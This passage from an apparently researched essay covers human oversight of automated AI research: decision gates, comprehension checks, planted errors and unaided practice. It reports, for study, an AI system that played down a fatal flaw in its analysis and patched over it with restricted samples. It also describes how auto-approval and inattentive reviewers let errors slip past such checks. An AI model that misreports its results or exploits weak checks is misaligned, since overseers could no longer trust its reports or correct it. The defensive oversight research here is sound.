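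*An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Studies weren't randomly assigned to the two formats, so researchers may have used registered reports for hypotheses they already doubted. Still, less selective reporting plausibly explains much of such a large gap.

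The gap is smaller for preregistration in general, where authors often file a plan without a journal's promise to publish. *Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons. In the first, 64% of preregistered publications had positive results, against 79% of others. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. Both preregistered groups included some registered reports. A more extreme case comes from parapsychology, where most scientists doubt that the effects exist. In *Study preregistration*, 16 of 100 preregistered hypotheses were supported, against 95 of 204 that were not preregistered.

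Early commitment doesn't seem to make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed registered reports alongside ordinary papers on similar topics. They saw no difference in novelty or creativity, and rated the registered reports much higher for rigor.

A laboratory that wants the same benefit would probably need to copy the journal's promise as well as its timing. If a negative result counts against the team, the thread owner has a reason to loosen the plan, even if she approved it early. The laboratory could promise in advance to treat the experiment as completed work whatever the result.

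Another problem is that an agent can run a trial in minutes and then write its "plan" already knowing the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for studies whose participants are AI agents. It requires researchers to disclose their pilot tests, fix the model version, settings and exact prompts, and separate confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones. An automated pipeline could go further by withholding the evaluation data from the agents until the plan has passed the gate.

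Some research systems already work partly this way. In the project described by *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), the agent proposed controls and diagnostics, and a physicist approved the definitions before they became fixed. Changing one afterward required the physicist's authorization. The stated purpose was to stop anyone from retuning the analysis after seeing the results.

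Early gates work less well for open-ended exploration, because nobody can write a precise acceptance rule for an unknown finding. They also miss defects that only appear in the results. A pipeline therefore also needs some gates after the experiments, even though the people deciding there will know what the team hoped to find.

### The HLER experiment

The most direct test of gates in automated research comes from HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system that takes a dataset and produces a draft economics paper. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) described an early version with gates at the choice of research question and at publication. The system generates candidate questions, screens them against the variables in the dataset and presents them to a researcher, who picks one or asks for a new batch with different constraints.

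Expert choice matters here because a candidate that looks promising may make no sense in its field. According to Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), the institute's AutoDiscovery system produced hypotheses that looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without expert context. In Zhu and Wang's main example, however, the researcher chose the system's top-ranked question, so it does not show whether human judgment changed anything.

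Zhu and Wang also warn of automated p-hacking, in which someone tests many hypotheses and reports only the one that reaches statistical significance. Their example had eight candidates. If all eight were false and a researcher tested them independently at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one positive result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The question gate doesn't prevent this, but it leaves a record of the questions the researcher passed over.

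*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) adds a third gate, where the researcher approves the identification strategy (the argument that a statistical relationship is causal) before seeing the final estimates. It also restricts the language model to reasoning. Deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, builds the data and computes the estimates.

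The evaluation compared 100 runs of this system with 100 runs of an unconstrained baseline, spread evenly over four datasets. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same prompts for the reasoning agents they shared. In the baseline, the model wrote its own code for data and estimation and moved from stage to stage without gates. Three experts judged every run.

| Runs out of 100 | HLER | Unconstrained |
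|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 83 | 37 |
| The causal argument was credible | 65 | 31 |
| The text matched the results | 78 | 29 |
| Counted as a critical failure | 16 | 72 |

The HLER column has only 16 failures, down from 72, even though the causal argument was not credible in 35 runs. This is because Zhu and colleagues count a run as a failure only when a defective output gets through. They recorded a successful "containment" if the researcher at a gate refused to approve a flawed study. At least 19 of those 35 runs must have ended this way.

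A gate is meant to stop bad work, so this is a reasonable measure of how often bad papers escape, but a poor measure of how often the pipeline does good research. Depending on how the three defects overlapped, between 26 and 65 of the HLER runs had none of them, compared with 28 of the baseline runs. The baseline's defects nearly always occurred together. If HLER's did too, the true figure is close to 65, and the system produced roughly twice as many sound studies as the baseline.

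The counting also weakens the blinding. Zhu and colleagues did not tell the experts which system produced each run, but a record that ended with a refusal could only have come from HLER.

In one withheld run, the system proposed to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China had affected inflammation, using city residents as the comparison group. The question passed the first gate. Deterministic code then showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, which undermined the comparison. In early drafts, the system played this down and tried to repair the analysis with restricted samples. After repeated reviews, AI reviewers eventually treated the problem as fatal, and the researcher refused to approve the study at the publication gate. A firmer refusal at the identification stage would have made the drafting and reviews unnecessary.

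To find out how much the gates contributed, Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies on two of the datasets, switching the gates and the deterministic code on and off.

| Failures out of 20 | With gates | Without gates |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic code | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) |
| Code written by the model | 9 (45%) | 14 (70%) |

The gates reduced failures by 20 percentage points averaged over the rows, and deterministic code reduced them by 30 averaged over the columns, so the gates account for less than half of the combined reduction. In the full system, their effect is a difference of three runs out of 20, which could easily be chance. Part of the effect also comes from how failure is defined, because withheld runs don't count as failures and only runs with gates can be withheld.

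Zhu and colleagues cautiously suggest that gates and deterministic code reinforce each other. Measured in percentage points, however, gates helped less when the code was deterministic. They lowered the failure rate by 15 points, compared with 25 when the model wrote the code, as one would expect if gates and deterministic code caught some of the same errors. The samples are too small to settle the question.

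The experiment also doesn't isolate the human contribution. HLER's gates included AI approval agents, which the baseline lacked, and nobody measured how long the researchers spent at each gate or what they looked at. Still, the gates and deterministic code together greatly reduced failures, most of all on unfamiliar data. On population registers from Qing-dynasty China, HLER failed in 4 of 25 runs and the baseline in 22. On UK Biobank, a health dataset that appears in thousands of publications, the baseline failed in 16 of 25.

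### How much effort a gate deserves

Zhu and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing a researcher's oversight effort between a gate at one stage and general oversight of the workflow. Let the total effort be 1, and let λ be the share spent at the gate. The best λ depends on four quantities:

- *a* is the productivity of effort at the gate.
- *z* is the productivity of general oversight.
- *n* is the number of candidate outputs that the AI generates at the stage.
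- *c* is a shape parameter for the candidates' quality. When *c* is high, they are all about equally good. When it is low, a few are much better than the rest.

They assume that the quality of the stage's final output is

Q = Q₀ × exp(z(1 − λ)) × exp(−c n e^(−aλ)).

Q₀ is the quality of the best candidate before any oversight. The middle factor is the benefit of general oversight, and the last is the loss from what Zhu and colleagues call the coordination burden, which grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with more effort at the gate.

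Taking logarithms gives

ln Q = ln Q₀ + z(1 − λ) − c n e^(−aλ),

and differentiating with respect to λ gives

−z + a c n e^(−aλ).

Moving a little effort to the gate therefore costs *z* in lost general oversight and gains a c n e^(−aλ). The gain shrinks as λ grows, so quality is highest where the two are equal. Solving for λ gives the rule:

λ* = (1/a) ln(c n a / z).

With the invented values a = 4, z = 2, c = 1 and n = 5, the researcher should spend (1/4) ln 10, or about 58%, of her effort at the gate. With a = 0.3 and the other values unchanged, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.75, so the formula gives a negative share. Since a share cannot be negative, the best choice is zero, which means dropping the gate.

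One natural reading of *a* is the reviewer's skill. The recommended share then changes as follows while she loses it.

| Gate productivity *a* | Recommended share of effort |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 or less | 0 |

At first she should spend more time at the gate, because each hour there achieves less. Then the share falls steeply, reaching zero once *a* drops to z/(cn), which is 0.4 here. A team that followed the rule strictly would remove the gate just when its reviewers had become bad at reviewing.

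The rule treats *a* as fixed, but practice at the gate helps keep a reviewer skilled. Without the gate she would probably get worse, and the team would never have a reason under the formula to bring it back. Removing the gate also does not restore quality. In this example, a skilled reviewer who divides her effort optimally gets output about 28 times as good, in the model's arbitrary units, as an unskilled one who has dropped the gate. Helping her regain the skill could improve output far more than any reallocation of her time.

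The recommendation also depends on what else she loses. If *a* falls from 4 to 0.3 and *z* falls in proportion, from 2 to 0.15, the formula gives a number above 1, so all her effort should go to the gate. Dropping the gate makes sense only if she loses the ability to judge particular decisions much faster than the ability to supervise the whole workflow. That seems possible for someone who follows agents all day but no longer designs experiments herself.

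Nobody has measured *a* or *z*, and the HLER experiment did not estimate them. Zhu and colleagues chose the formula for its simplicity. Q₀ drops out, so the recommended share stays the same when the model improves, which is hard to believe for a model that almost never makes mistakes. The rule is most useful as a reminder that a gate's value depends on the reviewer's ability.

### Where to intervene

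Other studies have compared different placements of human input. Agent Laboratory, an earlier research system, let users choose how often to give feedback. According to Liu and colleagues, its developers reported that human participation at every stage improved quality. Liu and colleagues got a different result when they ran AutoResearchClaw's 23-stage pipeline on ten machine learning topics under seven intervention schedules. They counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

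| Mode | Where input arrives | Interventions | Valid papers | Accepted, of valid papers | Accepted, of all 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 25% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final check | 3 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, draft, final check | 3 | 6 | 50% | 3 |
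| CoPilot | All six points in the two rows above | 6 | 8 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Phase boundaries | 8 | 7 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 | 50% | 5 |

The published acceptance rates leave out invalid runs. When those runs are counted as failures, as in the last column, CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step narrows from 87.5% against 50% to 7 of 10 topics against 5 of 10. CoPilot still comes first, but ten topics with one run each are too few to distinguish 7 from 5 with any confidence.

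Most of the invalid runs stopped at an automatic check that blocks drafting when there are no usable measurements, so they wasted computing time but misled no one. Reporting invalid runs separately from both good and bad papers would help, as it would for HLER's withheld studies. CoPilot then has 7 accepted papers, 1 substandard paper and 2 invalid runs, while Full-Auto has 2 accepted papers, 6 substandard papers and 2 invalid runs.

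The timing of human input seems to matter. Early interventions alone led to only 3 accepted papers, as did late interventions alone, while using both led to 7. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to a feasible 60, but well-designed experiments did not stop the system from overstating its results. Late interventions alone fell short because careful editing could not supply evidence that the experiments had not produced.

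The comparison between CoPilot and Step-by-Step is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues argue that approvals at unimportant stages add noise, though it is unclear how approving an output unchanged could make a paper worse. They also report inconsistent intervention counts, with 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in the results but 19 and 29 in the discussion.

More importantly, the interventions were scripted and no live reviewers took part. The usual worry about requiring approval at every stage is that people stop reading, and scripted interventions can't test that. The experiment measures the value of good advice delivered at certain points. It does not show whether a real person would have noticed the problem and given that advice, especially after reviewing many other requests that day.

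*PaperClaw* (2026) found less benefit from human steering. A fully autonomous run and a human-guided run, on different topics, both scored 7.0. Another autonomous run, which stalled before producing any measurements, scored 3.0, which suggests that people mainly help by rescuing weak runs. With so few papers, this evidence is little more than anecdotal, and automatic scores may miss some of what people contribute. *Agon* (2026) cites a comparison on AI-written manuscripts in which AI reviewers gave an average score of 7.73 and human experts gave 6.01, with some of the largest differences on scientific rigor.

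### Real numbers and a meaningless result

One of the ten topics was the failed comparison described earlier, in which all eight methods showed zero bias and the registry accepted the zeros because they were real measurements. The methods were forms of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The paper came from the Full-Auto run and scored 4 out of 10.

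Liu and colleagues report that a software check warned that the conditions were identical and had no variance, but the run continued. A gate tied to that warning would have stopped the run and shown the zeros to a person.

The more successful run used CoPilot, with scripted guidance to check whether the methods produced different outcomes, whether the slowest method fitted the time budget, and whether the logs supported every claim in the paper. The paper scored 8, but the guidance came at several stages, so we can't attribute the improvement to any one check. Still, checking whether the outcomes differ at all takes almost no effort, and a pipeline could require this check before it starts writing.

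### Pausing only when something seems wrong

Triggered gates are meant to save researchers' attention for the runs that need it. *TinyScientist* (Yu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a simple version of such a gate. The system divides research into thinking, coding, writing and reviewing, presents intermediate results as tables that the researcher can edit, and pauses for human input if the code fails or departs from the plan. The evaluation compared the quality of the finished papers with Agent Laboratory's and did not test the human steps.

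TinyScientist's trigger is easy to understand, but it would probably have missed the cross-validation failure, because the code ran and produced results for all eight planned methods. *MatHarness* describes a broader trigger that sends a decision to a person when the system cannot justify resolving an uncertainty or conflict by itself. This trigger depends on the system detecting the uncertainty or conflict.

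*ResearStudio* describes the opposite arrangement, in which the user can pause the agent at any moment, edit its plan or code, and resume. This gives an attentive researcher a lot of control, but it doesn't replace a gate, because the work continues if she is busy or hasn't noticed a problem.

AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause is more likely to stop when the system's confidence or estimated quality is low, when the stage is important, or when the researcher has often rejected that stage's output. It stops less often at stages she usually approves. According to the AutoResearchClaw guide, later runs automatically approve stages she has always approved, and the system adapts to her habits after five or more runs.

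This saves time if her approvals mean the stage is reliable, but a perfect approval record can also mean that she isn't reading. In that case her habit removes the check, and she can no longer correct the record by rejecting something at that stage.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a stage has a serious flaw in 5% of runs, and the system starts approving it automatically after five approvals in a row. A reviewer who catches only one flaw in five rejects 1% of runs, so she has a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of approving the first five. A perfect reviewer has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of approving them, because flaws are rare. With either reviewer, automatic approval will probably begin after five runs. About five flawed outputs would then pass in the next hundred runs, unless another signal caused a pause.

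The other signals offer some protection, but less against confident mistakes, which a hurried reviewer is also most likely to approve. A team could keep a random share of the pauses regardless of her record, to keep gathering evidence about the stage. It could also exempt the most consequential decisions from automatic approval, no matter how often people have approved them before. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recommends dividing decisions by risk, so that the system accepts low-risk ones automatically while people keep approval of safety-critical actions and judgment calls.

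### The time gates take

The AutoResearchClaw guide estimates that each CoPilot run takes 30 to 60 minutes of a person's time and 2 to 4 hours of autonomous work by the system. About 15 of the 23 stages proceed without human involvement. That is reasonable for one project, but a researcher overseeing eight runs a day would need four to eight hours for the gates alone. Adding more agents would require more reviewers or make review less careful. The gates also cause delays while agents wait for review.

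Few projects measure how much human time decision gates take. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* proposes that future tests record human time and the number of validated tasks completed per researcher-hour. The project did not record either in a usable form. Without these figures, a team can't tell whether a ten-minute gate prevents a week of wasted work or only interrupts someone.

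Software settings can also reduce the burden of a gate by removing human judgment from it. By default, AutoResearchClaw waits 24 hours for an answer, but a user can set it to approve the work when the time runs out. Another AI agent can also review and approve a stage through the same system. Either option may be sensible for a cheap experiment. For an expensive training run, the thread owner needs to know that the work will stay paused until she has read the evidence and decided.

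## Comprehension checks before sign-off

A blocking step gives the thread owner time to read the evidence, but it cannot ensure she understands it. Comprehension checks test whether she does, usually with a task that someone who only skimmed the summary would fail.

Nobody seems to have tested comprehension checks on people who supervise automated AI research. The evidence comes from psychology experiments, airport security, and people who write text or code with AI.

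### Why asking people is unreliable

People can sincerely say they understand something and be wrong, especially about how it works, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. So the easiest check, asking the person signing off whether they understand the experiment, can fail to reveal that they don't.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their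 understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures. Other studies have found the illusion in experts too. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

One likely cause, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. In the filter example, the thread owner knows that filter B raises the benchmark score, and she could easily mistake this for knowing how B chooses pages. AI may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people feel they already know whatever they could quickly ask an AI.

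Self-ratings can still be informative. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users rated their own understanding lower, and students' ratings correlated with their scores on a test. But these students lost nothing by admitting confusion, whereas a thread owner who admits it delays her agents' work.

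On the test, each student answered twelve questions about their own code without looking at it. Students who used agents scored much lower (a standardized difference of more than 0.8), although their programs met more of the requirements. How well a program worked was almost unrelated to how well the student understood it.

Careful review seemed to help. The six students who let edits through by typing the next prompt averaged 62%, while the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. The careful group also knew more to begin with, and still scored below the chatbot users' average.

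### Five kinds of check

A check can take several forms. The examples below use the filter decision.

| Check | What the thread owner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | States the result she expects before she sees it | "B will gain less than a point on questions that do not appear in the training pages." |
| Prior commitment | Records her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation | "Keep the current filter until we have run the retest." |
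| Explanation | Explains the experiment to a colleague, who can interrupt | How B ranks pages, and why that might raise the score |
| Questions | Answers questions about the code or design | "What would change if we deleted the step that removes duplicate pages?" |
| Reversal | Names the evidence that would make her withdraw approval | "A gain of less than 0.5 points on unseen questions" |

Asking for a prediction works as a comprehension check because someone with a vague understanding can rarely make a specific one. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration to scientists for much the same reason. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking a reviewer which failure she expects before showing her the test results.

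Committing in advance counters anchoring, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that it also leaves a record for later audits. Explaining the experiment to a colleague is closest to what Rozenblit and Keil did. It allows follow-up questions but takes two people's time.

The question about what would reverse the decision is the easiest to fake, because a good decision summary already has a row on this that the person signing off could copy. The software should hide that row until she has answered.

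Questions about code need care because many can be answered from a few lines. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers can often settle questions about maintainability by looking at the changed lines alone, but questions about functional defects require understanding the whole change. Questions about consequences are usually better than questions about names. For example, *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of programmers using GitHub Copilot on unfamiliar code, asked how an application would behave if a particular block were removed.

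### Three questions about filter B

In this invented example, the thread owner has the decision summary for filter B (a score of 63.5 against 61.0, and a 9% overlap with the benchmark) and can open the files behind it with one click. A colleague asks her three questions.

| Question | A skimmer's answer | An informed answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does B choose pages, and why might that favor pages with benchmark questions? | "It keeps higher-quality pages." | It scores pages by their resemblance to question-and-answer text, so quiz sites that repost the benchmark rank highly. |
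| What share of the benchmark's questions appears in the current filter's pages, and why does it matter? | "9%", or "none" | 1%, according to `overlap.csv`. If it were also 9%, leaked answers would probably raise both scores and could not easily explain the gap. |
| Suppose models trained on B's pages get 85% of the leaked questions right. Would you still approve? | "Yes, because the score is still 63.5." | No. The gain on the other questions would be only about 0.4 points. |

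The last answer depends on x, the score on the 91% of questions that did not leak. Since 0.09 × 85 + 0.91x = 63.5, x is about 61.4. If the current filter scores 61.0 on those questions too, B gains 0.4 points, which is below the 0.5 threshold the summary sets for reversing the decision.

The team should test its questions before relying on them. Balepur and colleagues gave a dozen of their own questions to two students who had not seen the code. The students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did not give away the answers. The team could give its questions to someone who has read only the summary and drop any that this person answers correctly.

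### Making people think before they accept advice

Some checks are meant to change the decision as well as measure understanding. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes someone think at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Doctors used such steps to reduce diagnostic errors before researchers tried them with AI.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analyzed the answers of 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave recommendations but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time.

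Each participant worked under two conditions drawn at random from nine. The paper reports six of the nine. One of the six had no AI. Two showed the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three were forcing designs, in which people either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the results for the choice of ingredient to remove.

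| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing increased correct answers by 0.66 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect, and reduced how often people followed the AI's mistakes by 0.36. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, people followed the AI's mistakes 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting half a minute.

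Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. In those cases, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with a plain explanation and about 67% with forcing, calculated from the averages. With a more accurate AI, forcing could therefore catch more errors and still lower average accuracy. That may be worthwhile where a wrong approval does far more harm than a needless delay.

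The study provides limited evidence for its well-known finding that people dislike the designs that help them most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower, and the difference was not significant. The finding rests mainly on a correlation, in which people who trusted and liked a system less did better when its advice was wrong.

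In a newer experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a language model's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Before giving feedback, one group identified the assumptions behind steps of the plan, another considered what would happen if a critical step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

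The assumptions group overlooked errors least often and the what-if group most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the assumptions group and the control group was not. The results for overall accuracy are harder to trust because they depend on the analysis. In the simple comparison, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. After adjustment for the task and for differences between people, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half the control group's. It is therefore unclear from this study whether questions about assumptions help.

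It does give some reason to doubt reversal questions, which resemble the what-if prompts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking reviewers what evidence would change their minds, but they did not test this.

There seems to be no controlled test of forcing for coding agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends adding friction where people accept suggestions by reflex, instead of adding the same friction everywhere. That advice is based partly on a study of twenty programmers who used single code suggestions, not agents that change many files at once.

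### Planted errors at airports

A planted error tests how a reviewer works when she doesn't know she is being tested, unlike a quiz, which she can prepare for. Airports routinely do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener responds, the system records whether she found the threat and gives her feedback. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

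*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport found 88% of the inserted threats. This probably overstates how well they would find real threats, because a screener could score well by learning what fake images look like. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% had visible artifacts or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report of baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of targets. A good score on planted threats doesn't guarantee good detection, although the two figures come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

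Planted threats might also improve detection by making threats seem less rare. In laboratory searches, people miss far more targets when targets seldom appear. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications and found that rarity made people more inclined to answer that nothing was there. This effect was large on average, though probably inflated, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results. Rarity did not reliably make people worse at telling targets from other objects. If rarity affects research reviewers the same way, they will miss a larger share of an agent's mistakes as the agent improves and mistakes become rare.

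Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planted targets in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched for rare letters among similar shapes, and the researchers mixed in extra trials that contained a target and gave feedback afterward. In one experiment, detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

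However, when students searched for both T and O but the planted targets were all of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested this was because planted targets drew students' eyes toward similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. A research team that plants only mislabeled averages may therefore make reviewers better at finding those but no better at noticing contaminated data.

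Caruso and colleagues found that the bias toward answering "nothing there" was stronger when people got feedback after every trial, presumably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. A team should probably tell reviewers promptly about each planted error but not give them positive feedback on every sound result they approve.

A second reader may work as well as inserted test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

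### What twenty planted errors can show

Suppose a team plants 20 errors and its reviewers catch 14, or 70%. With n errors and an observed rate p, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. For 14 out of 20, the interval runs from 48.1% to 85.5%. The reviewers might be missing half of all such errors or only one in seven.

If the team planted one error a week, it would need about five months to learn even this much. To narrow the interval to about ten points on either side, it would need roughly 80 errors, or a year and a half, and by then both the agents and the reviewers would have changed.

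Comparing individuals is harder still. Suppose four reviewers saw five errors each and caught 5, 4, 3 and 2. Two equally skilled reviewers would show a gap as large as the one between the best and worst here about one time in six, and picking out the best and worst of four makes such a gap even more likely. A team this small should use the results to find kinds of error that everyone misses, not to rank people.

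It should also count how often reviewers reject sound work. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20.

### Warning signs in approval records

The team already has approval records, and they accumulate faster than planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the work is more complex. Other warning signs are a falling rate of disagreement with the agent and fewer requests for additional evidence when the stakes rise.

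If a reviewer overrode the agent in 12% of cases last spring and 3% this autumn, she may have stopped reading, or the agent may have improved. Planted errors can help show which. If she still catches about as many as before, the agent has probably improved. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed planted error could lead to a break, a rotation or retraining for the reviewer.

Review times are also easy to fake, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. They are more useful as a reason to look more closely than as a target.

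### How checks fail, and what might help

A short conversation with a colleague is harder to fake than a written quiz, since the simplest way to pass a quiz is to give it to an AI. A time limit can also help. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) gave programmers two to three minutes to answer four questions about a piece of code. The code stayed visible, but the time was short enough to discourage them from leaving the reading until the quiz, when they no longer had the AI tool.

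The AI that writes the quiz may misunderstand the code in the same way as the AI that wrote the code, and would then mark a reviewer's correct answer wrong. The answer key should therefore be based on results from running the code. Mergify's *New hire on a codebase I didn't write* gives a good example. An engineer got a question wrong in his daily AI-written quiz, and the answer directed him to an existing software test that showed how the code behaves.

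Reviewers also learn what the quizzes cover, so if every quiz asks about leaked questions, they will check for those and little else. Teams can rotate the quiz questions and base planted errors on real mistakes from their own records, which are more varied and less likely to look artificial than errors one person would invent. People who did not plant an error should check that it looks plausible.

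Monitoring can cause resentment. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. A frightened reviewer may reject good work to protect her score, or spend her time looking for planted errors. Teams should tell reviewers in advance that the work will contain planted errors, report results for the group, and let reviewers see their own results but keep these out of pay and promotion decisions.

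The most serious danger is that a planted error gets into real results. At an airport, the fake gun exists only on the screen. A research team should likewise alter only the reviewer's copy, never the shared code or data. Agents should not be able to read that copy, because one could build its next experiment on a false number. Someone other than the reviewer should list each error before planting it. The system should reveal the error as soon as the reviewer decides, and it should block the pipeline until software has confirmed that none of the listed errors remain.

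### Use so far

Some working tools check comprehension in code review, but there is little evidence about them. When a reviewer approves a change, dkamm's *PR Quiz*, a GitHub add-on, uses an AI to write a multiple-choice quiz about it. The project can block the change until the reviewer passes. By default, the reviewer gets three attempts and ten minutes. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes a similar tool that uses Claude. Neither developer reports how many teams use the tool or whether it catches mistakes.

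Demand for review is growing. According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, more than one in five code reviews on the site now involve an agent. GitHub also cites research in which reviewers felt better about approving agents' code, even though that code left more hidden problems.

PR Quiz skips changes of fewer than 100 lines by default. This saves time, but it would be a poor rule for research, where a one-line change to a learning rate or a data filter can matter more than a thousand lines of plotting code. But quizzing the thread owner on all nineteen of an afternoon's approvals is impractical. A research team could instead quiz the owner on decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and on a small random sample of the rest.

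Science has rules about accountability but hardly any tests of it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, requires every author to accept accountability for the work and doesn't allow AI tools to be authors because they cannot take that responsibility. An author's duty resembles the thread owner's duty to answer for her thread, but journals generally take the author's word for it and don't ask her to predict a result or explain the code before she signs.

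No leading AI lab seems to have described a routine comprehension check for researchers who approve agents' experiments, or published how often its reviewers catch planted errors.

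## Regular unaided practice on sampled research tasks

Regular unaided practice is meant to keep researchers from losing their skills, and it also measures how much skill they still have. A comprehension check can show that a thread owner no longer understands what she approves, but it cannot restore the skill she has lost. Mitchell and colleagues recommend unaided practice partly so that an organization still has someone who understands the work well enough to oversee it.

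No AI lab seems to have published a trial of unaided practice. The evidence is about doctors, pilots and programmers, and it is more mixed than people who warn about deskilling usually suggest.

### A practice scheme, step by step

A research team could run the scheme like this:

1. Software sorts the live queue of tasks waiting for agents into four categories: design, debugging, analysis, and choosing the next experiment.
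2. Every two weeks, it gives each researcher a category and draws a task from that category at random. The order of categories is shuffled, but each comes up once in every four sessions.
3. An agent does the task as usual, so the project doesn't wait. The software hides the agent's work from the researcher, and a colleague handles any approvals.
4. The researcher attempts the same task without AI for up to four hours. If it is too big, she does what she can and writes down how she would do the rest.
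5. A colleague scores both versions against the same rubric without knowing which is which.
6. The researcher compares the versions, and the team records both scores and what each version missed.

Suppose the thread owner from the filter example, who hasn't built an evaluation in a year and a half, draws an analysis task from a colleague's thread. A new way of ordering the training data has raised a benchmark score by 1.8 points, and she has to decide whether the gain is real. The record might look like this (the entries are invented).

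| | Her version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the gain with the variation between runs | Yes | Yes |
| Looked for benchmark questions in the training data | No | Yes |
| Checked that both models saw the same amount of data | Yes | No |
| Conclusion | Probably real | Not yet shown |
| Score out of 10 | 5 | 7 |

The rows above the two-point gap are more useful than the gap itself. She did not think of contamination, which is also the problem she needed to notice in filter B. The agent did not compare the amounts of data, an omission her colleague can now fix in the live project. So practice, like reproducing an agent's results, can catch some errors in current work.

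The team should keep both the researcher's score and the agent's, not just the gap between them. If the agent improves from 7 to 9 while the researcher stays at 5, the gap doubles even though she hasn't gotten worse.

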